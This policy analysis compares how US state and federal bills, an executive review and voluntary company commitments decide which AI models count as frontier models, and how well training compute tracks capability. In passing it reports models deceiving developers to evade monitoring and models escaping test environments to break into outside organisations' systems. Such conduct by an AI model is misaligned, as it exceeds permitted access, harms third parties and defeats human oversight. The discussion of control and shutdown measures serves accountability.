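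A risk is "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. A critical safety incident usually involves actual harm, but deception can also qualify. A developer must report that its model deceived it to get around monitoring if this happened outside a test designed to provoke such deception and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

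Gluck points out that neither the California law nor its New York counterpart requires any specific test. A large developer sets its own risk thresholds and must keep to them. If it breaks its framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. By comparison, the European maximum was €600 million for the company in the previous section with a turnover of €20 billion.

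SB 53's $500 million revenue test decides only which developers have the heavier duties. CSIS describes the law too narrowly when it says that only models whose developers exceed that revenue are covered. Still, the compute threshold of 10^26 operations alone excludes most of the industry. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI's estimates put only three models above it: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The true number may well be higher, because developers of recent models publish little about their training.

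Unlike the European rules, SB 53 does not require developers to notify the state that a model has crossed the threshold. The documents that companies publish allow the public to infer which companies consider themselves covered.

### New York, before and after its amendment

The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047. According to CSIS, it applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million in compute. It also covered distilled models if their compute cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks legislators added this second test because DeepSeek-R1 had shown how capable a cheap model could be.

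Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that it would be extensively amended, and New York enacted the amendments in 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarizes them in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The only criterion for a frontier model is now training with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer is one with more than $500 million in revenue, as in California. The amendments removed the distillation test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Enforcement begins in January 2027.

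Dropping the distillation test leaves a small model distilled from a frontier model outside the act, even if it is nearly as capable. But CSIS notes that the old wording would have missed a small, dangerous model made by some other technique.

New York's act still differs from California's in several ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of 15 days, and the period starts once they have good reason to believe that one has occurred. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State. It lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write further rules, and it does not protect whistleblowers.

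New York also requires large frontier developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement on their ownership and contact details, which they must renew every two years. They also pay a share of the office's costs. The office must publish the names of the large developers that have filed, which would give the public an official list of companies. Neither California nor, so far, the European Commission has provided one. The list relies on companies to declare themselves, though, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid share of costs.

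### Illinois and the states that may follow

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring developers to have an outside party evaluate them. Both states had considered this requirement and removed it, New York after fierce opposition. SB 315 also places obligations on the evaluators. According to CSIS, its incident-reporting deadlines match California's.

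*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, treats the three laws as one approach built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Bailey defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Other states have bills at earlier stages. The Massachusetts bill uses the same two tests as California. Michigan's has no compute threshold and would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on all its models over the previous 12 months. This would cover efficient developers whose models stay well below 10^26, but it could miss a company that paid less for the same computation.

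The table compares the state laws with the bill that Newsom vetoed. For Illinois, it lists only the duties, which are where that law differs from the others.

| Law | Compute line | Company or cost test | Main duties | Exemptions | Maximum penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26; fine-tuning from 3 × 10^25 | Compute cost above $100 million; fine-tuning above $10 million | Safety protocol, ability to shut down, no release at unreasonable risk, yearly outside audit, incident reports in 72 hours | None for universities | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% |
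| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | All: transparency report, incident reports in 15 days, whistleblower protection. Large: published framework, quarterly summaries on internal use | None for universities | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act as first passed (2025) | More than 10^26, or distillation from such a model | Compute cost of at least $100 million; distilled models $5 million | Published safety protocol, incident reports in 72 hours | Universities doing academic research | $10 million, then $30 million |
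| New York RAISE Act as amended (2026) | More than 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | All: transparency report, incident reports in 72 hours. Large: published framework, quarterly summaries, registration | Universities doing academic research; the Empire AI consortium | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | – | – | Safety framework, compulsory outside evaluation, incident reports in 15 days | – | – |

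### Three cases

Suppose a software company had $20 billion in revenue last year and its best model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train. That is six times the EU threshold, so the company has all the EU duties for systemic risk. It has no frontier developer duties in California or New York, where revenue matters only once a model has crossed the compute threshold. If the company then adds 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model and the company immediately a large frontier developer.

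The second company is a start-up that has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for about $150 million. It had $40 million in revenue last year and $60 million over the past three years, and has spent $1.2 billion of its investors' money on AI development. In California and New York it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but it does not need a safety framework or have to register. Gluck describes California's $1 million penalty as applying only to large developers, so the company would not face it.

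SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have imposed their full duties on this start-up because their tests were based on a model's cost rather than its developer's revenue. The move to revenue protects young companies, but a model's danger does not depend on its developer's sales. The revenue test also applies with a delay, so if the start-up's revenue reaches $600 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028.

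A university can face stricter rules than the start-up. If a private university in California with $8 billion in annual revenue trained the same model on donated computing time, it would be a large frontier developer under SB 53. The law does not exempt universities, and its revenue test is not limited to income from AI, so tuition and hospital fees seem to count. New York would exempt the university to the extent that it was doing academic research, but would not exempt a company set up to sell the model. The case is hypothetical for now because very few universities could assemble that much compute.

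### The FRONTIER Act

In Congress, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a federal version on 23 July 2026. It is H.R. 9925 and had five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the line at 10^26 operations but has three tiers of developer:

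- a frontier developer has trained a frontier model or begun to train one;
- a large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months;
- a very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period.

The start-up above, with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in spending, would be in the middle tier, although it is in the lowest tier in California. The university would probably be in the lowest tier because its AI spending would be below $1 billion. Because a company has to meet both financial tests, a laboratory with no products could spend $10 billion of its investors' money on frontier models and still have only the basic duties.

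Those basic duties are a transparency report and incident reports within 72 hours. A large developer would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, pay for an annual independent audit of its compliance, report quarterly on its internal use of models, and register with the Commerce Department, which would publish the list of registrants. Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day a violation continued would count as a new one.

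A very large developer would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the department. The audit for large developers checks only whether a company followed its own framework. The verifier would assess whether the framework and the company's actual precautions were good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The verifier would report to the company and the department at least every six months, and the company would then have 14 days to explain what it was doing about any recommendations.

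The bill would also allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would apply to all three tiers. The Secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. If the developer asked for a hearing on day 10, the deadline, the Secretary would have until day 40 to decide and five more days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it based on new findings. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

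Such an order would name one developer and particular models. It would also cover modified versions of those models and later models trained largely on their output, but competitors could continue their own work.

The department could raise the compute threshold and the financial tests by regulation, but not lower them. If it found a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, it could not lower the threshold to include it, and the Secretary could not issue an emergency order because the model would not be a frontier model. The European Commission can designate such a model. The restriction gives companies certainty, but it leaves the bill open to the objection Newsom made to SB 1047.

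The bill, which has not become law, would override state laws on the same subjects. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to take it up in September and to add rules on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. On 17 September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the AI bills approved by House committees over the summer had reached a vote of the full House. By early December, there was no sign that the FRONTIER Act had reached one.

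### The White House's secret line

The executive branch has its own designation, which does not depend on compute. CSIS traces it to April 2026, when Anthropic gave only selected users access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Officials considered requiring a review before release, but the order President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary one instead. According to *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, a summary by the law firm K&L Gates, the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval of AI models.

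The review applies to "covered frontier models", which officials identify using a secret capability threshold. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, another law firm's summary, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber operations, and to decide what result makes it a covered model.

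Such a test can identify a small model that is very good at hacking, which a compute threshold would miss. It suits a review before release but comes too late to trigger precautions before training.

In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that officials showed the framework to more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, at a meeting on 4 August. Under the framework, developers give the government and selected "trusted partners" access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its public release. The framework applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption for open models in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. This exemption is hard to justify on security grounds, because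 a developer cannot withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it.

There is dispute over how voluntary the review is. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a model as a national security risk. Events in June support that view. On 12 June the government issued an export directive that barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and 高 reports that Anthropic had to take both offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one.

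The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules, and reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A smaller developer cannot tell from any public document whether its next model would be covered.

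The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages in September. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Marcus (2026) found that the pages contained very little of the framework. The government also agreed that month to release more documents, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director has since declined to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

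## Commitments that companies join by signing

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced in Seoul in May 2024, apply only to the companies that sign them, so officials do not have to decide who is covered. Under the White House's secret framework, officials decide which models are covered, although developers are formally free to refuse the review.

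The UK government named sixteen signatories as the summit began. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. Four companies have joined since, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. They are Magic and Nvidia from the United States and MiniMax and 01.AI from China.

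### The promise to stop

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, contains no compute threshold and covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Each signatory decides which of its models, if any, meet that standard, whereas in the EU the Commission can overrule the company.

Signatories had to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, each company sets thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without precautions, and explains how it chose them. The company also describes how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. Companies can base the thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk or the safeguards in place, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed them.

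Suppose a company sets its threshold at the ability to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and tests during training show that its new model can do this. The company may add safeguards, such as filters on questions about pathogens, and continue if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. It has committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards are good enough. The company itself decides where the threshold lies, what the tests show and whether the filters work. Its home government may advise on the thresholds "as appropriate" but has no veto.

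This stop clause makes no exception for competition, so a company would have to stop even if a rival with an equally dangerous model did not. It also has no rule for choosing which of several companies should stop. If two companies reach the same threshold in the same month, both must stop, but if one has set its threshold higher, only the other, more cautious company must.

The text provides for no inspector, no penalty, and no procedure for removing a company that breaks its commitments. Signatories may also change their approach to any of the eight numbered commitments, including the one that contains the stop clause, if they publish the change and their reasons.

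### Twelve frameworks out of twenty

METR (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in March of that year, a month after the Paris deadline. Its first comparison, in August 2024, had covered only three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), so the deadline probably had some effect. The effect then wore off, as METR still counted twelve in December 2025. Williams and Freund gave the same count in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI article updated in March 2026. The twelve companies are ten of the original sixteen signatories and two of the four that joined later, or 60 per cent of the total.

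METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) concludes that all eight broke the commitment, and notes that they include every Chinese signatory.

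Some of these companies were not competing at the frontier, so the count may overstate how much the missing frameworks would have added. Mistral has since signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires it to give the AI Office a framework but not necessarily to publish it.

### What the frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, is the most detailed study of the twelve documents. It scored each one against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

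The scale is demanding, and SaferAI's researchers helped to devise it, so a low total does not mean that a company broke its Seoul promises. The study also scored what companies wrote rather than what they did. But some individual results bear directly on the commitments. The Seoul text calls for thresholds whose breach somebody can assess, yet every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. Companies typically used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition.

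Eight of the twelve companies scored 25 per cent or less on committing to pause if their safeguards fell short. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI left all final decisions to its leadership, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Meta clearly committed to stopping development, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios.

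The word "uniquely" considerably weakens Meta's promise. Once any company has released a model that enables a given attack, Meta could build an equally dangerous one without crossing its own threshold, because its model would not uniquely enable the attack. Google DeepMind also measures some capabilities against "widely available" models. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could lower standards across the industry, because each company's lapse shifts the baseline for the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. That may be true, but the stop clause in the text the companies signed contains no comparison with competitors.

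### How companies weakened the promise

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was studying them. In February 2025 xAI had committed to having outside testers attack its safeguards, and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some emergencies. By August the first commitment was gone and the second had become "may notify". Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from its threshold for models that speed up AI research, which had mentioned doubling the rate of progress. It also added a provision that lets it justify a release by how little risk the model adds to that from competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, although the Seoul text asks for reasons.

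Anthropic has changed its policy more often and, eventually, more radically. When Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus in 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned an early promise about ASL-4, a planned higher tier of safeguards. Anthropic's page of past policy versions did not highlight the change, but a document linked from that page discussed it.

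On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Under earlier versions of its framework, it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

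Anthropic benefits commercially from not having to stop, which is a reason to treat the argument with care but does not refute it. By its own account, the company gave up the promise before it had faced the situation it describes.

Williams and Freund point out that the promise had always been weaker than it looked. The first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards whenever a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection.

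Anthropic's old and new policies both depend on what competitors do. Under the old one, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and adds to them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which is the usual situation, because that uncertainty used to be a reason to keep safeguards and is now a reason not to add them.

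The new version also sets a later threshold for AI that does AI research. In the old version, the next threshold was a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and reaching it obliged the company to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The threshold is now a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic now only recommends that the industry as a whole make such a safety case.

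Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it on balance. They think Anthropic was unlikely ever to have paused, and that an honest statement is better than a promise the company would not keep. They also agree with Anthropic that the old policy gave a company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration could force the company to stop. The Seoul clause has the same problem, because it also relies on companies to judge their own models. Instead of promising to pause, Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, including its reasons for going ahead. Williams and Freund value these reports, but note that Anthropic still largely assesses itself and that other companies may drop their promises without publishing similar reports.

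Because Anthropic published its reasons at length, it can argue that it complied with the Seoul text even though it gave up the text's strongest commitment. METR's *Published company policies* lists four further revisions, up to version 3.4. In the autumn of 2026 the company also took some unilateral steps, which a later section covers.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the president's new term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon had signed in Seoul but did not sign the accord, and no company from outside the United States signed it.

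According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too;
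- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The hacking provision follows several incidents that the signatories had disclosed themselves. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had reported similar accidents.

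The other layers would add to what most of the six companies had promised before. When Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' frameworks on internal audit, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI got zero, Google DeepMind and xAI 10 per cent, and Anthropic 25 per cent. Only OpenAI scored well on oversight by a board committee, with 90 per cent. But a good score for a document does not guarantee much about a company's conduct. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

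None of the four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must stop. If an auditor finds that the controls do not work, the board must have them repaired, but the company can continue training in the meantime. In this respect the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments, which four of the six companies had at least tried to write into their frameworks as some form of pause or shutdown.

A company that breaks the accord faces no legal consequence. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. The text leaves open the possibility that Congress or regulators may later turn the measures into rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting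 responsibility for safety.

### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on 9 November, President Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced a longer text with different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four research and civil society groups, including SaferAI, also supported it.

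The declaration stayed open for new signatures. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the list of signatories but leaves out Sakana AI without explanation.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and xAI and Nvidia are missing from both lists.

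Developers that signed the Paris Call promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", wording that gives them wide discretion to decline. They commit to having mechanisms for shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, and governments and developers jointly promise common evaluation methods and faster warnings of serious incidents.

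The Paris shutdown promise complements the Seoul clause, in which companies said when they would stop but left themselves to judge whether that point had been reached. In Paris, they promised to be able to stop without naming any circumstances in which they would, so a company could fully comply by building a shutdown switch and never using it.

The Paris Call also commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. This gives governments a role that they lack in the White House Accord. However, companies already have to follow any binding standard, and the declaration creates none. It has no deadlines, common risk limits or sanctions, and the French group CeSIA told the press that it lacked teeth. Its commitment to verification is also uncertain, because the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety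 and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version omits the word from that passage.

### Who signs and who does not

The table shows which companies joined each agreement, using the first-day list for Paris. It includes DeepSeek as an example of a prominent developer that has joined none of them.

| Companies | Seoul 2024 | White House 2026 | Paris 2026 |
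|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| 01.AI, Amazon, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, MiniMax, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | Yes | No | No |
| Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |

The Seoul commitments brought in companies from six countries at once without any legislature having to agree on a measure, an advantage that none of the laws in the previous two sections has. They cover dangerous models regardless of training compute, provided that the developer signed and admits that the model is at the frontier. Legislators also drew on the commitments. Williams and Freund note that companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the European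 rules.

California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but this gives companies a reason to lower their legal risk by changing "will" to "may" in their frameworks. xAI made this kind of change in August 2025, a month before Governor Newsom signed the law. There is no evidence that the bill was the reason, but every company that revises its framework from now on has this incentive.

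The main weakness is that the companies whose restraint matters most do not have to join. A careful company loses little by signing, since it would have done most of the work anyway, while a reckless one can refuse to sign, or sign and do nothing. Voluntary agreements therefore mostly affect companies in between, which care enough about their reputation to sign but would otherwise have done less. The increase from three frameworks to twelve suggests that there are quite a few such companies. But the three Chinese signatories published nothing, so the agreement's reach has so far been mostly nominal in China, where American companies' strongest foreign competitors are based.

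Companies can also pick the agreement whose terms suit them, since neither agreement prevents it. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined the accord under which they police themselves, but not the one that mentions oversight by national authorities. They may have had reasons other than the terms, such as their own government's absence from Paris.

In the policy that dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic goes well beyond signed commitments and argues that third parties should govern all relevant frontier developers, decide which must make a case for the safety of their systems, and judge whether that case is good enough. Anthropic has an interest in such a regime because it would also bind its competitors. Somebody would have to draw up the list of relevant developers, which again raises the question of how well training compute, or anything else, identifies them.

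## How well training compute identifies dangerous models

Training compute can identify dangerous models only if models trained with more compute are more capable, and if more capable models are more dangerous. Researchers have measured the first relationship closely. It is strong among models built by the same method but much weaker among models from different companies and years, which are the ones a regulator has to compare. They have studied the second relationship less, but an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is relevant to it.

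### What extra compute buys

The classic evidence for the first link is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues wrote at OpenAI. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, its error in predicting text. As long as the model size suited the budget, the loss followed a simple rule:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. If the method stays the same, going from the European threshold to the American one would therefore lower the loss by about 11 per cent. Even small differences in loss tend to go with large differences in what a model can do.

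Meta's Llama 3 models allow a fairly clean comparison of training compute and benchmark scores, because one company trained them all in the same period by similar methods. The scores below are for GPQA, a set of graduate-level, four-choice science questions on which guessing gets 25 per cent. They come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and the compute figures are calculated with the formula 6 × N × D.

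| Model | Estimated training compute | GPQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10^23 | 33% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10^24 | 47% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 37 billion active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 | 59% |

Among the Llama models, scores rose with training compute, but with diminishing returns. The first increase in compute, about ninefold, added 14 points, and the second, sixfold, added 4. Meta also used the largest model to improve the smaller ones, which probably narrowed the gaps in score.

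DeepSeek-V3 does not fit the pattern. It came out in December 2024, five months after the largest Llama model, and was trained with less than a tenth of the compute, but it scored 8 points higher on a benchmark in DeepSeek's own tests. The Llama model is above the European threshold, and DeepSeek-V3 is well below it. One benchmark is weak evidence, and a developer can train with a particular kind of test in mind. Still, scaling laws don't rule out such a result, because they describe what a developer gains by using more compute with one method, whereas a legal threshold is applied to models trained with many different methods.

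### The same capability for less compute

Algorithmic progress is a reduction in the compute needed for a given result through better model designs, training methods or data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of text prediction halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

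Halving every eight months means a gain of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times, per year. The time it takes for a capability that needs 10^26 operations to need only 10^25 is then:

years = log(10) / log(2.8) ≈ 2.2

At this rate, a capability that took exactly 10^26 operations to reach in January 2026 would take fewer than the European threshold by the spring of 2028. That drop would take 3.9 years at the slow end of the interval and 1.4 years at the fast end.

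Newer figures are mostly guesses, because the leading companies no longer publish their methods. In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov estimated that training techniques that became available in 2026 cut the compute needed to train an equally good model to about a third. In Nesov's example, if Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train with the older techniques, an equally good model would now take about 10^26, the American threshold. After two more years of similar gains, it would take about 10^25.

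The average rate can mislead because progress may come in jumps and depends on model size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain they could explain to a few changes, especially the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That switch helps large models far more than small ones, so a small laboratory cannot count on its training becoming 2.8 times as efficient every year. The calculation above is more reliable for models near 10^26 operations than for those a university might train.

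### Frontier models below the American threshold

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who co-wrote the 2020 scaling paper, said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. He said that some took much less, and that the models below the threshold include some that advanced the frontier of AI capability.

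McCandlish attributes many of the recent gains to better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up further as AI systems take over more algorithm research, even if training runs do not grow much. He still considers compute an important basis for AI development, but thinks regulators should also look at what models can do and how much they accelerate research.

The totals are low even though they include post-training, in particular reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by McCandlish that backslashN points to.

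Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, so outsiders cannot check the statement or tell which models it covers. The statement also supports the company's case for a lower threshold. Anthropic backed SB 53 with 10^26 as a starting point, and since June it has asked for 10^25 for large developers. Saying that it needs less compute than people think is also good publicity. On the other hand, according to 凤凰网, McCandlish admitted that disclosure hurts the company competitively and that a lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. The second point assumes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, whose figures it cannot see. On balance the statement is credible, but figures for individual models would make it much more useful.

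Nesov guesses that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, took more than 10^26 operations to train, that Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably took less. If so, the American threshold would still cover the model whose hacking ability alarmed the White House in the spring, but it would miss several models that are nearly as capable.

Nesov first estimated the first training run of the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 operations, but later had to revise this down. Such estimates are difficult partly because they depend on the number format used in training. Nvidia's older chips do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and its Rubin chips do 4.4 times as many. An outsider who knows which chips a company used and for how long, but not the format, can therefore be wrong by the same factor.

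The statement also helps explain why Epoch AI's estimates in May put so few models above 10^26, and none of Anthropic's. Secrecy may be one reason, and another may be that most of Anthropic's models are below that threshold.

California requires transparency reports only for new frontier models, even when the company is a large frontier developer. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model under the law, however capable it is, so the same company may have to report on one model but not on the next.

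### Compute after pre-training

The scaling laws describe pre-training, but developers now get much of a model's usefulness from what comes afterwards. Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is still good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. He adds that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore end up with quite different abilities.

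The European and Californian rules both count the compute used for reinforcement learning, and they treat one operation of it the same as one operation of pre-training. But there is no good reason to expect the two operations to add the same amount of capability.

Suppose one developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 0.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, while another uses 5 × 10^25 and 4.5 × 10^25. Both models total 9.5 × 10^25, just below the American threshold, so the total can't be used to tell which is better at long programming tasks. The second model may be much better, or it may be worse if its developer had few good tasks to train it on.

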